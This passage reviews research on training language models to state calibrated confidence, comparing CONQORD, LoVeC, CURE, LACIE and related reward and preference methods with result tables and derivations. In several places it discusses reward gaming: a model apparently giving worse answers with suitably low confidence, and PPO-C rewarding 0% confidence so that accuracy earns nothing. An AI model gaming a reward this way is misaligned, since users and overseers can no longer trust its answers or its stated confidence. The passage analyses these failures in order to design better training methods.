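No published study appears to have trained a model with a Brier reward for stated confidence using labels from a preference reward model. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests a related penalty for RLHF as future work, but notes that it needs known correct answers, which open-ended tasks usually lack. The penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and correctness, so it isn't a proper scoring rule.

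An older method works without the missing label by using only the order of the reward model's scores. In *When to Trust LLMs*, Tao, Yao and colleagues (2024) first trained a single reward model to match confidence to quality, as PPO-M does. PPO with this reward model lowered ECE but also reduced accuracy. They suspect that the language model took a shortcut by giving worse responses with suitably low confidence, which is the same failure that the Brier score causes on its own.

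Their final method, CONQORD, keeps an ordinary reward model for quality and adds a second reward for agreement between confidence and quality. For response i, with confidence c and quality score R, the second reward is

Σⱼ (cᵢ − cⱼ)(Rᵢ − Rⱼ),

summed over the other responses j. It is positive when the better of two responses also has the higher confidence. They added 0.4 times this sum to the quality score.

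The formula has two weaknesses, and PPO-C shares both. First, with n responses, the sum is linear in cᵢ, with a slope of n times Rᵢ minus the average score, so the best confidence is 100% for any response above the average and 0% for any response below it. Second, the formula compares responses to different prompts, where the constants don't cancel, so the reward can favour higher confidence on a wrong answer than on a right answer to another question.

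The table compares each model before and after CONQORD training. GPT-4 judged the answers against reference answers, and the correlation is between stated confidence and correctness.

| Model and test | ECE before | ECE after | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.633 | 0.186 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 23.9% | 23.9% |
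| Zephyr 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.213 | 0.147 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 42.1% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.338 | 0.023 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 32.4% | 32.9% |
| LLaMA-2 13B, TruthfulQA | 0.589 | 0.494 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 30.5% | 30.1% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.459 | 0.227 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, Natural Questions | 0.359 | 0.237 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 45.8% | 45.0% |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 0.226 | 0.028 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 34.8% | 35.0% |
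| LLaMA-2 13B, Natural Questions | 0.389 | 0.292 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 50.4% | 49.8% |

Both measures improved in all eight comparisons, so quality scores from preference data carry some information about correctness. The second reward also seems responsible for the improvement, because ECE fell as Tao and colleagues increased its weight from 0 to 1. But the correlations stayed weak. Mistral's very low ECE mostly reflects an average confidence close to its accuracy of about a third, and LLaMA-2 13B was still badly overconfident on TruthfulQA.

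Mistral's results also differ from what the formula predicts. If the model had stated only 0% and 100%, such a low ECE would have meant that its stated confidence was almost always right, and the correlation would have been close to 1. Training evidently did not push the model all the way to the extremes that the reward favours.

### Log scores on judged sentences

The closest test of a real scoring rule outside checkable answers is by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*. Their models write a paragraph about a person, place or other subject and give a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A judge compares each sentence with search results and rates its accuracy from 0 to 10, without seeing the confidence figure. If f is the rating and c the confidence, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the main part of the reward is based on

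f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c).

This is the logarithmic score with a graded label, and it is highest when c equals the expected rating. The researchers' code also raises the rescaled reward to the power of 1.5, which slightly favours overconfidence. For a sentence with a 70% chance of a rating of 10 and a 30% chance of 0, the best value of c rises from 70% to about 72%, too small a change to matter on a scale with steps of 10%.

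During GRPO, the judge was a frozen copy of the model being trained. In the tests, GPT-4o rated the sentences instead. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on subjects from WildHallucinations, the dataset used for training. The models gave their confidence in sentences from a fixed text and from text they wrote themselves. ECE is adapted for graded labels, and the rank correlation is between the models' confidence and GPT-4o's ratings.

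| Training | ECE, fixed text | Rank correlation, fixed text | ECE, own text | Rank correlation, own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.151 | 0.59 |
| GRPO, absolute difference | 0.108 | 0.54 | 0.104 | 0.60 |
| GRPO, squared difference | 0.087 | 0.55 | 0.093 | 0.62 |
| GRPO, logarithmic score | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.082 | 0.63 |
| DPO, labels from GPT-4o | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.054 | 0.62 |
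| DPO, labels from Llama-3-8B | 0.098 | 0.58 | 0.078 | 0.60 |

The squared difference is the Brier score applied to a judge's ratings, so this row is the closest to a direct test of the transfer. Training with the squared difference improved on supervised fine-tuning by both measures. Zhang and colleagues attribute the logarithmic score's larger gain to its being a proper scoring rule that penalizes confident errors sharply. The squared difference is also proper, so only the sharper penalty could explain the gap between the two gains, and that gap is small on the models' own text.

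The logarithmic score alone rewards a false sentence stated with no confidence as much as a true one stated with full confidence. The reward included only a small bonus for accuracy, yet the models didn't learn to write false sentences to get a good score, at least in one pass over the data. The average rating was 0.73 after GRPO, compared with 0.72 for the original model, and the paragraphs were about as long as before.

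DPO did well with pairs that contained the same sentences but different confidence figures, with the judge's rating in the preferred version and a random figure in the rejected one. A preference algorithm can therefore teach calibrated confidence when the pairs are built from accuracy ratings. Replacing GPT-4o with the weaker Llama judge raised ECE after DPO from 0.050 to 0.098 on fixed text. But it lowered ECE after supervised fine-tuning from 0.152 to 0.090, so the better judge didn't always produce better calibration.

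The researchers also tested the GRPO model on TriviaQA, which has known answers. Its ECE was 0.063 and its AUROC 0.69, compared with 0.693 and 0.50 for a baseline that only asked for a confidence figure. Supervised fine-tuning alone gave a lower ECE of 0.020, but an AUROC of only 0.56. Training on judged paragraphs therefore gave the model some ability to tell right short answers from wrong ones.

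These results support using a scoring rule on judged text, but the judge, GPT-4o, rated factual accuracy, not preference. It could also consult search results, which a judge of advice or style wouldn't have. Two people rated 312 sentences to check GPT-4o, and the rank correlation between its ratings and theirs was 0.88. That is high, but a rank correlation can't show whether GPT-4o's ratings are too generous overall, and a scoring rule would pass any such error on to the model.

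### A judge whose scores are probabilities

If a scoring rule copies the judge's errors, one remedy is to calibrate the judge first. Agnihotri and Kapoor of FuturixAI tested a calibrated judge, built by their company, as a source of rewards. The judge is a language model with about 26 billion parameters and a special output layer. It reads a problem and a response, but no reference answer, and gives a probability that the final answer is correct.

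The researchers asked each question with the two options in both orders and averaged the results. They then adjusted the probabilities with two parameters, fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. They used this reward to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. For comparison, they used a judge with the same underlying model and took its probability from the ordinary next-token output.

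The calibrated judge had an ECE of 0.074 and the ordinary judge 0.141, measured on the answers each trained model produced. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the calibrated judge, 75.5% with the ordinary one and 76.9% with an answer key. The accuracy difference between the two judges is within the noise of a single training run.

These figures measure the judge's calibration, and they show that a judge can supply fairly accurate probabilities while the model it scores is changing. The experiment didn't test whether the trained model, Qwen3-1.7B, becomes calibrated, because the model stated no confidence and the researchers measured only its accuracy.

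The judge did worse on hard problems. When the researchers trained only on the 1,758 problems that the model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Its ECE rose to 0.11. On the full training set, its average had been 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy. If the model had stated its confidence and earned a Brier reward based on these probabilities, the best policy would have been slightly underconfident on the full set and 11 points overconfident on the hard problems. This is a derivation, but it means that the fix would fail on hard problems, where users need it most.

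The judge was also overconfident on other material. Of the answers it scored above 0.9 before the adjustment, 87–94% were right in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following, but only 74–76% in graduate-level science and code. Refitting the two parameters on 100 labelled code answers lowered the ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

Preference data can't replace those 100 labels, which record whether an answer is correct. On two benchmarks made of preference pairs, the 8-billion-parameter reward model predicted the preferred response better than the calibrated judge did, with Brier scores of 0.079 against the judge's 0.160 on one and 0.153 against 0.214 on the other. On single answers labelled for correctness, the calibrated judge did better, with 0.184 against the reward model's 0.217. Agnihotri and Kapoor haven't yet used such a reward model in reinforcement learning, so it is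 untested how well a language model's confidence would follow the reward model's scores.

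## Moving preference-side corrections to checkable answers

Leng and colleagues built PPO-C, PPO-M and CDPO for preference training. No published study seems to have run any of them with a program that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The claims below about how they would behave with such a reward are therefore derived from their formulas, and the experiments come from related methods that build preference pairs from correctness labels.

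### What removing the bias would do

PPO-C deletes the stated confidence from a response before scoring it, then adds a bonus or penalty that depends on that confidence. The deletion doesn't change a checker's score, because a checker ignores stated confidence.

PPO-M's retraining also has nothing to correct here, because there is no reward model that prefers high confidence. Models trained on checkable answers still become overconfident, but that bias isn't the cause, so removing it wouldn't help. Deleting the stated confidence figure is still worthwhile if the checker is a language model that reads the whole response.

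That leaves PPO-C's confidence bonus and PPO-M's pairs as the parts that might help.

### PPO-C with a 0/1 reward

Let R be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let a be the model's recent average accuracy, which takes the place of PPO-C's running average reward. With the usual weight of w = 2, the reward for an answer with stated confidence s is

r = a + 2s(R − a).

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is a + 2s(p − a). This rises with the confidence s when p is above the average a and falls when p is below it. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving 100% confidence on questions where it does better than its average and 0% on questions where it does worse.

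Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half its questions and a 50% chance on the other half, so a = 0.7. The table compares three ways of stating confidence.

| Policy | Confidence on easier half | Confidence on harder half | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain | 100% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Best under PPO-C | 100% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
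| Honest | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

The policy that maximizes PPO-C's reward sorts the questions as well as honest confidence does, but its stated confidences are no better as probabilities than always stating 100%. They also depend on the model's accuracy on other questions. For a question the model gets right 70% of the time, the confidence that maximizes reward is 100% if the model's average accuracy is 60%, but 0% if the average is 80%. Training may stop short of these extremes, as it did with CONQORD, whose reward is also linear in confidence.

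Fixing PPO-C takes only a small change to its reward. RLCR's reward, 1[correct] minus the Brier score, simplifies to 2sR − s². PPO-C's reward is 2sR − 2as, plus the constant a, so replacing 2as with s² turns PPO-C into RLCR. Under PPO-C, each extra point of confidence carries the same penalty, so if the first point raises the expected reward, so does the last. Under RLCR, the penalty for each extra point grows with confidence, and raising confidence stops increasing the expected reward at s = p. The conditions that Tan and colleagues derived lead to the same conclusion, because PPO-C's reward meets their condition for honesty only at s = a.

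PPO-C also weakens the incentive to answer correctly. A right answer earns 2s more than a wrong one, so at 0% confidence both earn a. On any question where p is below a, the model can state 0% and receive a whatever it answers, so a small improvement in accuracy earns nothing. RLCR's incentive is weak on hard questions, but it doesn't disappear on every question below the average as PPO-C's does. Lowering w to 1 restores half of the ordinary incentive at 0% confidence, but the best confidence is still 0% or 100%.

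A checker solves one of PPO-C's problems. A reward of 1 means the same thing on every question, so comparing an answer's reward with the average over many questions makes more sense than it does with a reward model's scores.

### Comparing answers to the same question

GRPO already computes the average reward for each group of answers to a question, so a developer might use that average in place of a. An answer's confidence bonus is then w(R − R̄)(s − 0.5), where R̄ is the group's success rate. Averaged over the group, the bonus equals w times the covariance of confidence and correctness, which is positive when right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones.

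Adding 20 points to every confidence figure in the group leaves the covariance unchanged, so this reward can't correct general overconfidence. A group of eight wrong answers, all stated at 95% confidence, gets no bonus or penalty. If the model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones on a question, the expected bonus is zero at every confidence level, so the reward doesn't move stated confidence towards the success rate. It also doesn't teach the model which questions are harder.

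A reward based on relative confidence can still help if something else sets the absolute level of confidence. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning at several points and had it answer repeatedly from each one to see how often it would be right. A small network estimated confidence at each point from the model's internal state. The reward combined correctness with the gap in average confidence between the points that usually led to a right answer and those that usually didn't. They trained the small network separately with cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, which kept its values on the scale of probabilities.

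On five mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter model had an average ECE of 0.091 with this reward and 0.130 with plain GRPO, using the same kind of network to read confidence in both cases. On one of the tests, though, ECE was higher with this reward (0.070, compared with 0.045). Average accuracy was 61.8% with this reward and 62.1% with plain GRPO. Unlike the covariance reward, this reward is just the average confidence if every point in a solution usually leads to a right answer, because there is no second group to subtract.

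Comparing answers across questions may be more useful than scoring each answer on its own. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that four rewards of the second kind, including RLCR, left most confidence scores high on a set of mathematics problems. The paper's method, CARE, ranked answers best overall, though RLCR had a lower ECE on questions like those in training.

### Confidence pairs labelled by a checker

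PPO-M could keep the form of its pairs but have a checker decide which version is preferred, the one with high confidence if the answer is right and the one with low confidence if it is wrong. The calculation for the original pairs then applies, with p as the chance of being right instead of the share of responses that labellers chose. High confidence adds log(p/(1 − p)) to the reward, which is positive exactly when p is above 0.5. Basing the pairs on correctness is an improvement, but an answer with a 55% chance of being right still gets the same high confidence as one with a 95% chance.

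Adding more confidence levels doesn't solve this on its own. If training always favours the higher of two levels for right answers and the lower for wrong ones, it favours the top level overall whenever p is above 0.5, however many levels there are. Each pair of neighbouring levels needs its own threshold t, halfway between them. Multiplying the loss by 1 − t for right answers and by t for wrong ones makes training favour the higher level only when p is above t. The table shows the reward for moving up a level when p is 0.6.

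| Move | Threshold t | Equal weights | Weights set by t |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 50% | 35% | +0.41 | +1.02 |
| From 50% to 80% | 65% | +0.41 | −0.21 |

With equal weights the best figure is 80%, and with the adjusted weights it is 50%, the level closest to 60%. If the levels were 10 points apart, the best figure would be within 5 points of the true probability.

Graded labels, such as the 0 to 10 ratings Zhang and colleagues used for LoVeC's DPO pairs, can also produce intermediate figures. By the same kind of calculation, the best figure is the rating that sentences of that type get most often, which can be 6 or 7. If the only ratings were 0 and 10, the best figure would again depend only on whether p is above 0.5.

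Training on these pairs with DPO worked about as well as GRPO with a logarithmic score. Across two models, three datasets and two ways of eliciting confidence, DPO had the lower ECE in nine of twelve comparisons and the higher rank correlation in six. On TriviaQA, the DPO version of Llama-3-8B had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.069, both close to the GRPO version's. A developer with a checker could create graded labels by sampling several answers to each question and using the share that are correct, though these labels would have the same limit as DCPO's group success rate.

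### CURE: corrected pairs for long answers

CURE, introduced by Liu and Wang in *Think Through Uncertainty*, is the clearest case of a preference method carrying over to checkable answers. It trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to break a long answer into separate claims and give a confidence for each. An automated fact-checker labels each claim by comparing it with retrieved evidence, so the labels reflect correctness, though less reliably than an answer key would.

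Liu and Wang found that adding a Brier score to the GRPO reward gave a weak and brittle signal for answers of this kind, because the responses in a group make different claims. Suppose one response makes ten claims with 100% confidence and nine are right. Its average Brier score is 0.10. Another makes ten claims with 50% confidence and five are right, so its average is 0.25. The overconfident response gets the better score because more of its claims are right.

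GRPO also learns only from the confidence figures that the model itself writes, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. If a model states low confidence once in a hundred responses, a group of eight responses has about an 8% chance of including an example. Constructed preference pairs can include figures the model would rarely write.

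CURE has three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the format, and a round of GRPO rewards claims that are relevant and possible to check.
2. The model writes four responses to each prompt, and the one with the worst Brier score becomes the rejected response. A larger language model rewrites its confidence figures and the reasoning behind them, but leaves the claims alone. Supported claims get more than 80%, unsupported ones get close to 0, and claims with inconclusive evidence get about 50%. DPO then trains the model to prefer the rewritten version.
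3. GRPO rewards correct claims. A mask keeps this reward away from the confidence tokens, as in DCPO.

The table shows the model's results at each of these stages on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to produce false claims, and on a biography-writing test.

| Latest training stage | FactBench ECE | FactBench AUROC | Biography accuracy | Biography ECE | Biography AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
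| None | 0.162 | 0.541 | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.137 | 0.563 | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.620 |
| GRPO for relevant, checkable claims | 0.157 | 0.605 | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| DPO on confidence | 0.159 | 0.648 | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| GRPO for correct claims | 0.136 | 0.667 | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

The DPO stage improved the ranking of claims on both tests and on a third, LongFact, where AUROC rose from 0.598 to 0.656. It barely improved ECE on FactBench but more than halved it on biographies, where the previous stages had made the model badly overconfident.

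CURE's final ECE on biographies, 0.189, is still worse than the original model's 0.124. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's lower ECE to uniformly low confidence that happened to match its low accuracy. That can't be the whole explanation, because uniform confidence would give an AUROC of 0.5, and the original model had 0.691, slightly above CURE's final AUROC. Confidence was also measured differently for the two models, using token probabilities for the original model and the figures CURE writes for CURE.

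Most of the improvement survived the last stage, in which the reward ignored confidence. AUROC rose slightly on FactBench and fell slightly on biographies. This is direct evidence that calibration learned in a preference stage can survive later reinforcement learning on correctness. It doesn't show how much the mask contributed, because the published ablations don't include a run of the same stage without the mask.

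### What joint training got wrong

Liu and Wang also trained the model after stage 1 on correctness and calibration together, to test whether the separate stages were necessary. They varied the number of responses in each GRPO group and tried a Brier score that gave more weight to the less common wrong claims. All results are for FactBench.

| Training after stage 1 | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
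|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint GRPO, groups of 4 | 82.2% | 0.181 | 0.198 | 0.608 |
| Joint GRPO, groups of 8 | 83.2% | 0.165 | 0.181 | 0.612 |
| Joint GRPO, groups of 16 | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| Joint GRPO, groups of 16, weighted Brier | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| GRPO on calibration only, weighted Brier | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
| DPO on confidence | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
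| DPO, then GRPO for correct claims (CURE) | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

Joint training made the model more accurate but hardly better at distinguishing its correct claims from its incorrect ones. About 95% of its confidence scores were above 0.9. Training on calibration alone didn't improve this ability either, so conflict between the two goals can't be the only problem.

Which method does best depends on the measure, however. Joint training with groups of eight had the best Brier score, and GRPO on calibration alone matched CURE's ECE. The DPO stage alone made the Brier score worse. This fits the derivation for labelled pairs, in which the pairs teach a model to sort claims into likely and unlikely but not the right probability for each. Liu and Wang put more weight on AUROC, which suits their purpose because CURE drops low-confidence claims from its final answers. Someone who needs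 claims given 80% confidence to be right 80% of the time would put less weight on AUROC.

The joint reward also differs from RLCR's. Each claim earned its correctness, plus 1 minus its Brier score, minus a fixed penalty. If the penalty was 0.6, as in the main experiments, a false claim with 0% confidence earned 0.4, so adding such claims would have raised the reward. Accuracy rose, so the model doesn't seem to have exploited this, but the experiment is weaker evidence against RLCR than against this reward. LoVeC is evidence in RLCR's favor, since GRPO with a scoring rule worked well there on similar text.

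CURE's gains in ranking did extend to another model, Qwen3-4B, whose AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66 on FactBench and from 0.51 to 0.67 on biographies.

### LACIE: pairs judged by a listener

None of these methods corrects an authoritative tone, which a checker doesn't measure. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) present an early method that covers both tone and stated confidence figures. They had Mistral-7B write ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions and compared the answers with the known ones. A second copy of the model, acting as a listener, read each response with the answer blanked out and decided from the phrasing whether to accept it.

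The DPO pairs follow this order of preference:

1. right and accepted, or wrong and rejected (equally good);
2. right but rejected;
3. wrong but accepted.

The ranking lets a hedged wrong answer tie for first place with a confident right one, the same weakness the Brier score has on its own. It also encourages more caution than PPO-M-style pairs do. If the three places score 1, 0.5 and 0, sounding confident has a higher expected score than hedging only when the chance of being right is above two thirds.

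The table shows results on new TriviaQA questions, with confidence measured as the listener's probability of accepting an answer. The control used preference pairs with right answers ranked above wrong ones, regardless of the listener's judgment.

| Model | AUROC, original | AUROC, correctness pairs | AUROC, LACIE | ECE, original | ECE, correctness pairs | ECE, LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
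| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Correctness labels alone gave much smaller gains in AUROC, so the listener's verdict helped. But the same listener provided both the training pairs and the test scores, which could inflate LACIE's results. A small study with people is more convincing. On questions whose answers they didn't already know, participants accepted 32 wrong answers from the original Mistral-7B and 17 from the LACIE version. They accepted almost as many right answers from the LACIE version (30) as from the original (31).

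The trained Mistral model also declined to answer 25% of the questions, up from 1%, although none of its training pairs contained a refusal. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, compared with 39% for the control, while the share of informative answers fell from 99% to 90%. These models are now old, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues didn't combine the method with reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

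### Pairs without a correctness label

*Direct Confidence Alignment* uses preference pairs that contain no information about correctness. The rejected response is the model's own answer to a multiple-choice question, including its stated confidence. The preferred response is the same answer with the stated confidence replaced by the token probability of the chosen option. The method needs neither a checker nor a labeller, so it could run alongside either preference training or verifiable-reward training.

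It brought stated confidence closer to token probability only for Gemma-2-9B. The rank correlation between the two rose from 0.34 to 0.42 for that model, but fell from 0.19 to 0.13 for Mistral-7B and from 0.28 to 0.23 for Llama-3.2-3B. Gemma may have improved only by stating high confidence more uniformly, since both of its measures were already mostly between 90% and 100%. The effect on accuracy was also unpredictable. On TruthfulQA, Mistral's accuracy fell from 33% to 21%, while Llama's rose from 30% to 38%.

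The paper doesn't test whether the new figures match accuracy better. They probably wouldn't for models like those Yaldiz and colleagues studied, which reason first and then give their final choice a probability close to 1. Training on pairs built from those probabilities would teach the models to state nearly 100% confidence whether they were right or wrong.
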